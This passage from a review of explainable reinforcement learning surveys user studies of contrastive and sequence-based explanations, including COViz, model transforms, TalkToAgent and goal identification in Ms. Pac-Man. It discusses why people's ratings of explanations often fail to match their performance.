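|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 31% | – |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward decomposition | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part in both studies. The second study's close replication of the result is impressive, although its participants always saw the combination last, when they had had more practice. The researchers also say that each method alone beat guessing. That can be true only if participants could choose "indifferent" as a third answer, as in the earlier study by Septon and colleagues, because guessing between two components would score 50%.

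People's preferences did not match their performance. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, some because they found it confusing. Participants' confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the explanations.

Changing only one action often makes little difference to the agent's path. When the researchers chose moments by the difference between Q-values, the agents tended to return to their original path so quickly that the two courses looked almost identical. The same happens with the courier at L1, where the second-best action is to wait, so the alternative is the same trip one step later. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. This would make the simulation closer to what people mean when they ask about a route or a driving style, but someone would have to specify the sequence.

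### Changing the task until the foil is the better choice

Users may expect the foil because they don't know something about the task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) looks for the missing fact by changing the model of the environment until the agent does what the user expected. In one example, a taxi drives away from its passenger, and the user doesn't know that it needs fuel. The system first lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but the taxi still drives away. When the system then removes the need for fuel, the taxi goes straight to the passenger. The likely explanation is that the user overlooked the need for fuel.

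The user's expectation takes the form of a partial policy, which gives an action for some states and leaves the others open. The system has a list of possible changes, such as removing a condition for an action or ignoring every outcome of an action except the likeliest. It searches for the sequence of changes that

1. makes the retrained agent choose the expected action in every state for which the user has an expectation, and
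2. changes the original model as little as possible.

Suppose the user expects the courier to choose Short and then Fast. If we ignore the chance of falling, Fast is worth −1 + 10 = 9 in W, so Short is worth 8, more than Long. This one change is enough to produce the expected behaviour, so the explanation is that a robot driving Fast can fall.

If the user expects Short and then Slow, ignoring falls at Slow would not make the agent choose them. Slow would be worth 7 in W and Short would be worth 6, which is still less than Long. With the risk of a fall unchanged, the agent would choose them only if the cost of driving Slow dropped from 3 to less than 1. So the explanation for this foil is the cost of driving Slow, and the system can find it only if its list includes a change of costs.

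If the user says only that they expected Short, both answers fit. Under the smallest-change rule, the system might report the danger of driving Fast to someone who never thought of driving Fast. The method also can't distinguish a user who was unaware of a fact from one who gave it less weight. Someone who knows that the robot can fall, but thinks a fall does little harm, would expect the same route as someone who doesn't know it can fall.

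The search is slow because the agent may have to learn a new policy for every combination of changes. Finkelstein and colleagues save time by starting from the policy already learned, first updating the states that a change directly affects, and testing groups of changes together. If letting the taxi through all walls makes no difference, they don't need to test each wall separately. In one of their 12 environments, the basic search took more than seven times as long as the fastest version. The fastest version was somewhat less accurate, but the retrained agent still chose the expected action in at least 84% of the relevant states, on average, in every single-agent environment.

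The researchers simulated a user instead of recruiting people. They hid some facts about the environment, such as the fuel, and calculated the best policy without them. The behaviour this user expected was therefore always the optimal solution to a slightly different task. Real users may have inconsistent expectations that no change to the model would reproduce.

### Leaving the interpretation to language models

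Most of these methods require the user to name an action or describe a policy formally, but *TalkToAgent* accepts questions in ordinary language. It uses five agents, all running on the language model GPT-4.1 by default. A coordinator chooses a tool for the question and fills in details such as the time interval. A coder writes any program the tool needs, an evaluator checks the result, a debugger suggests corrections and an explainer describes the outcome in words.

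The researchers tried it on a standard control problem with four connected water tanks. A trained agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the lower tanks at the desired levels. The system can turn a question about a foil into three things:

- **A changed action.** "Why don't we set pump 1 to 2.5 volts?" fixes the voltage for the interval in question.
- **A changed behaviour.** For "Why not act more conservatively?", the system adjusts the agent's original actions by a factor α.
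- **A new policy.** "Why not use an on-off controller?" makes the coder write a program that switches the pumps between two voltages.

After the interval, the trained agent takes over again. The system compares the simulated water levels and rewards with those from the original run, and can split the rewards by component and by time.

For a changed behaviour, each new action depends on the previous one:

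new actionₜ = new actionₜ₋₁ + α · (original actionₜ − new actionₜ₋₁).

With α below 1 the voltage changes more slowly, and with α above 1 it overshoots. If the agent raised a pump from 4 to 8 volts and left it there, α = 0.3 would give 5.2 and then 6.0 volts, while α = 1.5 would give 10 and then 7.

This is one reasonable reading of "conservative", but an operator might mean keeping the tanks well below the rim, which could require faster changes. For the courier, "more careful" could mean taking the dry corridor or driving Slow in the wet one, and smoothing its actions would achieve neither. The formula also adjusts the actions the agent originally chose, so it doesn't show how a cautious agent would react to the new water levels.

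The researchers tested how well the coordinator understands questions by writing 90 of them and repeating the test ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the intended tool for 97.5% of the questions with a few examples in the prompt, and for 96.6% without examples. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors involved questions about behaviour, such as a request to "keep the same action", which fits more than one tool. GPT-4.1 also filled in all the details correctly. These scores are high, but the researchers decided what each question meant, and vague questions from operators of a real plant would be a harder test.

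Writing a new policy is the most error-prone task, because the program can fail to run or do the wrong thing. The researchers tested ten such requests seven times each, with up to ten attempts per request. Common errors were lists of the wrong length, calls to functions that don't exist and mismatched data types. Other programs ran but did not follow the request, for example by failing to set a pump to its maximum when a tank was low. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same error. Adding the debugger greatly reduced the number of attempts and failures. The system handles only simple rules and rejects requests for more advanced controllers.

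*TalkToAgent* is one of the few systems that check the foil before explaining it. Its evaluator compares the simulated course with the user's words. But the evaluator is also a language model, and it can check the course only against what the user wrote.

Even a correct simulation can lead to a wrong explanation. An operator asked why the agent doesn't do the opposite of its usual actions for a while, to stop the level in the first tank from briefly moving the wrong way. According to the paper's main text, this would reduce the problem in the first tank at once but make it worse in the second. According to the answer printed in the appendix, it would amplify the problem and destabilise both tanks. The two accounts contradict each other about the first tank, which is the one the operator asked about.

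## What people learn from these explanations

The operator of the water tanks might well have found the contradictory answer clear and helpful. Researchers who ask people to rate explanations would then count it as a success, but they can reach a different conclusion if they instead ask people to predict, compare or correct an agent's behaviour.

### Ratings and tests

Ratings of preference, satisfaction and trust show whether people like an explanation, but they are poor evidence of understanding. Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 people who had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with contrastive explanations, complete ones or none. Contrastive explanations led to more trust than complete ones, but not to significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people with complete explanations were less sure that the system had acted correctly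 than people with none. They may have noticed real weaknesses, or the detail may have confused them. We can't tell which, because Winikoff asked people how well they understood the system but didn't test their understanding.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) call on researchers to measure what people can do with an explanation. They argue that an explanation has a purpose and an audience, and that a high rating doesn't show that it serves either. Ratings can also depend on who answers and how researchers phrase the questions, which makes results hard to reproduce.

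They propose tests for two purposes, debugging an agent and working with it. Applied to the courier robot, the main ones look like this:

| Test | Question about the courier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will it do in the wet corridor, W? | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about a long course of action |
| Goal | Did its training reward speed or safety? | Requires several agents trained with different rewards |
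| Sub-goal | Which place is it heading for? | Researchers have no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual change | What would have to change for it to drive Fast in W? | The smallest change is expensive to compute |
| Joint task | How many parcels do a person and the courier deliver? | A team can do well without explanations |
| Conflicts | How often do the two block each other? | Hard to measure |

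Researchers can also record how long people take to answer, which is easy to measure but very noisy.

Choosing the better of two agents, a common task in studies of policy summaries, is not on this list. It resembles a buyer's decision, but people can choose correctly from a superficial cue, such as an emptier Pac-Man board. Repairing a fault, as in the ACTER study, is closer to what a developer does, but someone can understand why a car crashed without knowing which manoeuvre would have prevented the crash.

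Every test also favours some explanations over others. If an explanation states that the courier drives Slow in W, asking people for the courier's next action in W only tests whether they have read the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers therefore accept that each of their tests limits what the explanations may contain.

Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings, because people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike, even if it would help them. Ratings are also more informative when researchers compare them with performance, since a user who is confident and wrong may be worse off than one who never saw an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a control group that receives either no explanation or a plain description of the agent's next action. Their paper proposes these tests but does not try them out on people.

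### Naming the agent's goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put the goal test into practice. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward:

- **Eat dots:** 1 point for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** 1 point for each.
- **Survive:** 0.5 points for every time step without losing a life.
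- **Lose a life:** minus 0.5 points for every time step alive.

The last goal is deliberately irrational, to find out whether people would recognise behaviour that no sensible player would show.

The researchers compared four types of explanation. Two were about the agent's future: a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training, and text with a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps. The other two were only about its next action: a saliency map and a sentence naming the action. Each of 100 online participants answered four questions with each type, for a total of 400 answers per type. For each question, they chose among the four goals and stated their confidence. In the table, "confident" includes "very confident".

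| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Felt understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy on average, and usually between 21% and 29% with 400 answers. People did better than that only with the video or the expected rewards. With the expected rewards, most of the improvement came from the agent whose goal was to lose a life. People recognised it 50.5% of the time, because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, but their accuracy for the other three goals was close to chance. With the video, people did better than guessing for all four goals, and their accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts.

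The sentence naming the next action seemed to help people recognise the agent that tried to survive, with 46.5% correct. But people chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this explanation, and choosing it that often at random would have been correct 36% of the time for that agent. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People evidently had their own ideas of why an agent would attend to a ghost or a dot.

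With the video, people's confidence was somewhat informative, as accuracy rose from 31% among "unconfident" answers to 60% among "very confident" ones. When the explanation gave the next action in words, accuracy was 29% among unconfident answers and 21% among very confident ones. People were right about half as often with this explanation as with the video but felt they understood it almost as well, so asking users would have given little reason to prefer the video.

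This is good evidence that people can infer more from a stretch of behaviour than from a single decision, but the comparison favours the video. A clip of an agent hunting ghosts comes close to showing the answer, while a single move to the left is compatible with several goals, so people may have understood the sentence and still had to guess. No group watched ordinary clips of the agent, so we don't know whether choosing a clip of a similar situation helped. Towers had helped to develop the video and expected-reward methods. The researchers regret asking only four questions per explanation and including no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants found the instructions confusing.

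Towers and colleagues write that two earlier studies also found that people performed poorly despite high confidence. In one of them, which combined HIGHLIGHTS with reward decomposition, bars showing the reward components significantly improved people's judgements, so poor performance is not inevitable.

How a sequence is presented can also matter. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) tests whether people can recognise the personality that a game character's policy is meant to express. Thirty people read lists of coarse action labels and chose between two descriptions of the character. They were right in 68.0% of 900 judgements, compared with 50% for guessing. On half of the 30 lists, at least 80% of people were right, but on five lists fewer than 40% were. A bare list of actions can evidently mislead readers about a character's personality, perhaps because it leaves out the situations in which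 the character acted.

### Working alongside the agent

Explanations during a shared task have to be useful within seconds. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested such explanations in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. For one group, the agent announced its current subtask, such as putting an onion in the pot, in writing. For a second group it did so aloud, and a third group played with a silent agent. The analysis covered 38 people, who each played four rounds of 80 seconds.

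Participants paired with the silent agent averaged 125 points, compared with 114 for those who received explanations (p = 0.136). The groups with explanations improved faster, by 9.3 points per round compared with 4.6 (p = 0.087), and the researchers suggest that explanations may speed up adaptation. But the averages and rates of improvement imply that these groups started about 18 points lower and were still slightly behind in the last round, so they may have improved faster because they had more room to improve. With so few participants, the study could reliably detect only large effects.

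People felt less of a bond with the agent when it spoke. They rated the bond at 3.23 out of 7, compared with 4.26 for written announcements and 4.65 for silence. This was the only one of 13 ratings on which the groups differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. The agent reconsidered its subtask at every time step, so it often announced one thing and did another. Several people who received written announcements didn't notice them at first, whereas spoken ones were hard to ignore. Fernandes and Sardinha think the voice made the agent seem like a partner who should keep promises. Their study didn't test this directly, but it is plausible. If they are right, the low rating was a fair judgement of unreliable announcements.

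In an earlier study of teamwork in Minecraft by Paleja and colleagues, novices did better when the agent reported what it was doing, but not when they saw its complete decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations. Participants rated the explaining agents more highly whether or not their own performance had improved.

### Results across the methods

The next table compares results for the main types of sequence-based explanation. The last column shows whether people's ratings, preferences or confidence matched their performance.

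| Explanation | Task | Measure | Effect | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | Compare two Pac-Man agents | Choosing the better one | 2.4 times the odds with random clips | Partial: no gain in confidence where accuracy rose most clearly |
| Demonstrations with wrong paths to correct | Learn how two robots move | Predicting the path | No significant effect | Yes: felt understanding didn't differ either |
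| Task diagrams for teams | Work out who does what and when | Correct answers out of 6 | 4.25, against 3.1 with policy graphs | Partial: higher rating only for completeness |
| Text by a language model | Match a summary to an agent | Choosing among three clips | No significant difference from HIGHLIGHTS | No: 75.5% preferred the text |
| Old and new policy side by side | Accept or reject an update | Right choice when the update was harmful | 72.7% on the board with the largest difference, 42.0% on the corrected board | No: the corrected board seemed clearer |
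| ACTER sequences | Correct a car crash | Crashes corrected | 17.0%, against 18.5% without the alternative action | No: higher ratings for ACTER |
| COViz with reward decomposition | Judge a driver's priorities | Correct judgements | 64%, against 42% and 45% for the parts | No: 26 of 49 people ranked the combination last |

The exact searches for counterfactual sequences are missing, and so is COUNTERPOL, because researchers have not tested whether people learn from them.

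The effects shouldn't be used to rank the methods, because the studies differ in their tasks, comparison groups and participants. Someone who guesses will pick the better of two agents half the time, but will rarely find the one action that prevents a crash. Researchers compared ACTER with an explanation that already named the responsible action, and HIGHLIGHTS with random clips, so an ACTER sequence might well be more useful than a random clip, and a HIGHLIGHTS summary might not help anyone correct a crash. Participants ranged from paid online workers to small groups of young adults, and in every study in the table the researchers tested their own method. Gyevnar and Towers call for shared benchmarks because such results are hard to compare.

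The last column shows that people's preferences can overstate or understate how much an explanation helps them. People preferred the text and the ACTER sequences but didn't perform better with them. With the policy updates and the COViz combination, they performed best with an explanation they didn't prefer. So researchers can't correct for this by assuming that ratings are always too generous.

### Why people can feel informed and do no better

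People may be satisfied with something that merely sounds like an explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this outside reinforcement learning. It asked 189 people to choose the best age for invented retirees to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each practice case, everyone saw the correct answer. One group also received a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. Another received an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money. A third group received no explanation.

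In the test that followed, people were off by 2.52 years on average after useful explanations, 3.05 years after empty ones and 2.87 years after none. Errors were significantly smaller after useful explanations than after empty ones (p = 0.0025), but not significantly smaller than after none (p = 0.073). People who had received useful explanations did earn significantly higher bonuses than both other groups. People were about equally satisfied with the computer program whether its explanations were useful or empty. Those who made smaller errors rated the explanations as more helpful (r = −0.32), but they had seen their errors after every test case, so they may have judged the explanations partly by their own scores.

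People may also value explanations that confirm their existing beliefs. In pilot tests, Narayan noticed that participants often found an exercise more informative when it matched what they already thought about the robot. An exercise that corrects a misconception should teach them more, but it can leave them feeling less sure.

Long sequences may require people to remember too much. Gajcin and Dusparic suspect this happened in their crash study, where participants had to connect several states and actions with an outcome. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reports a related problem among 340 people who predicted a model's judgements about wine and mushrooms. Decision-tree explanations were harder to recall than to read, which significantly lowered accuracy. Explanations that listed weighted factors did not have this problem.

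In the study design of *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an Atari agent's next action while looking at a readable version of its policy, and rate their trust in a separate task. Correct answers show that participants can follow the policy's rules, but not that they could anticipate the agent without seeing them.

Direct evidence that load causes the gap is weak. Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant difference in mental demand between written and spoken announcements, though a pilot group had felt overwhelmed when the agent reported its subtask at every time step. Narayan's participants did not find learning significantly more taxing when they had to analyse wrong paths and explain their answers. In the goal study, people rated the video the easiest to use, even though it covered a whole stretch of behaviour, and they found the chart of expected rewards the hardest. The way an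 explanation presents a sequence may therefore matter more than the sequence's length.

Gajcin and Dusparic also suggest that experts might benefit where their participants didn't, but the experts in the Minecraft study did worse with explanations. Those were experts at the task, though, and an expert in reinforcement learning who is looking for a fault may need something else. Towers and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from age, education, gender and prior knowledge of AI and the game. These accounted for 22% of the variation, and the researchers conclude that none of them predicted performance. *CausalXRL* (2026) includes a study with domain experts, who found its causal graphs useful for interpreting agents' strategies. There were too few of them for statistical comparisons, so it remains unclear whether experts would also perform better.

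Even a good explanation can't make much difference when a task is so easy that almost everyone succeeds or so hard that almost everyone fails. Narayan suspects that one study had both problems. Participants did much better with the taxi than with the skateboarding robot, which left little room to improve on the taxi task and little room to do worse on the robot task. Success was also rare in the crash study, so that task may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

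A finer score can detect differences that a count of correct predictions misses. Besides counting correct paths, Narayan measured regret, the difference in total reward between the robot's best path and the predicted one. Suppose two people wrongly predict that the courier will take Short. One expects it to drive Slow afterwards, for an expected return of 5, and the other expects Fast, for a return of 4. The real route returns 7, so their regrets are 2 and 3, although a count would mark both predictions as wrong. On the delayed test, the difference between Narayan's two tasks was significant for regret (p = 0.007) but not for the number of correct paths (p = 0.202). Regret still didn't show any benefit from the exercises, so coarse scoring can't be the only reason none was found.

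### Checks that need no people

User studies are slow, and their results may apply only to the people who took part. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measures that don't depend on users. The method learns logical rules from an agent's recorded behaviour. The activation rate measures how well these rules match the agent's actions, and feature coverage measures how much each feature of the environment contributes to its decisions. Two distances measure how much two sets of rules differ in form and in meaning, for example before and after further training.

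*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) describes a system that scores written explanations by how well they represent the recorded data and the task. The stated reason is that evaluation by people is prone to bias.

Such checks can catch mistakes about the agent that a satisfied reader may miss, but they only test the behaviour that was recorded. If a summary of the courier is correct except that it shows the robot driving Fast in W, it would still get a perfect fidelity score on ordinary runs.

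Precision is the share of a text's statements that are correct. It has a similar weakness when the judges have seen only the agent's behaviour, as with the language-model summary that gave the wrong reason for a random agent's failures. Precision also doesn't penalise omissions, so a text that mentions only the dry corridor can get a perfect score while leaving out the one thing a user needs to know.

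Even a summary that is ideal for a computer viewer may do little for people, as the grid task of Lage and colleagues showed.
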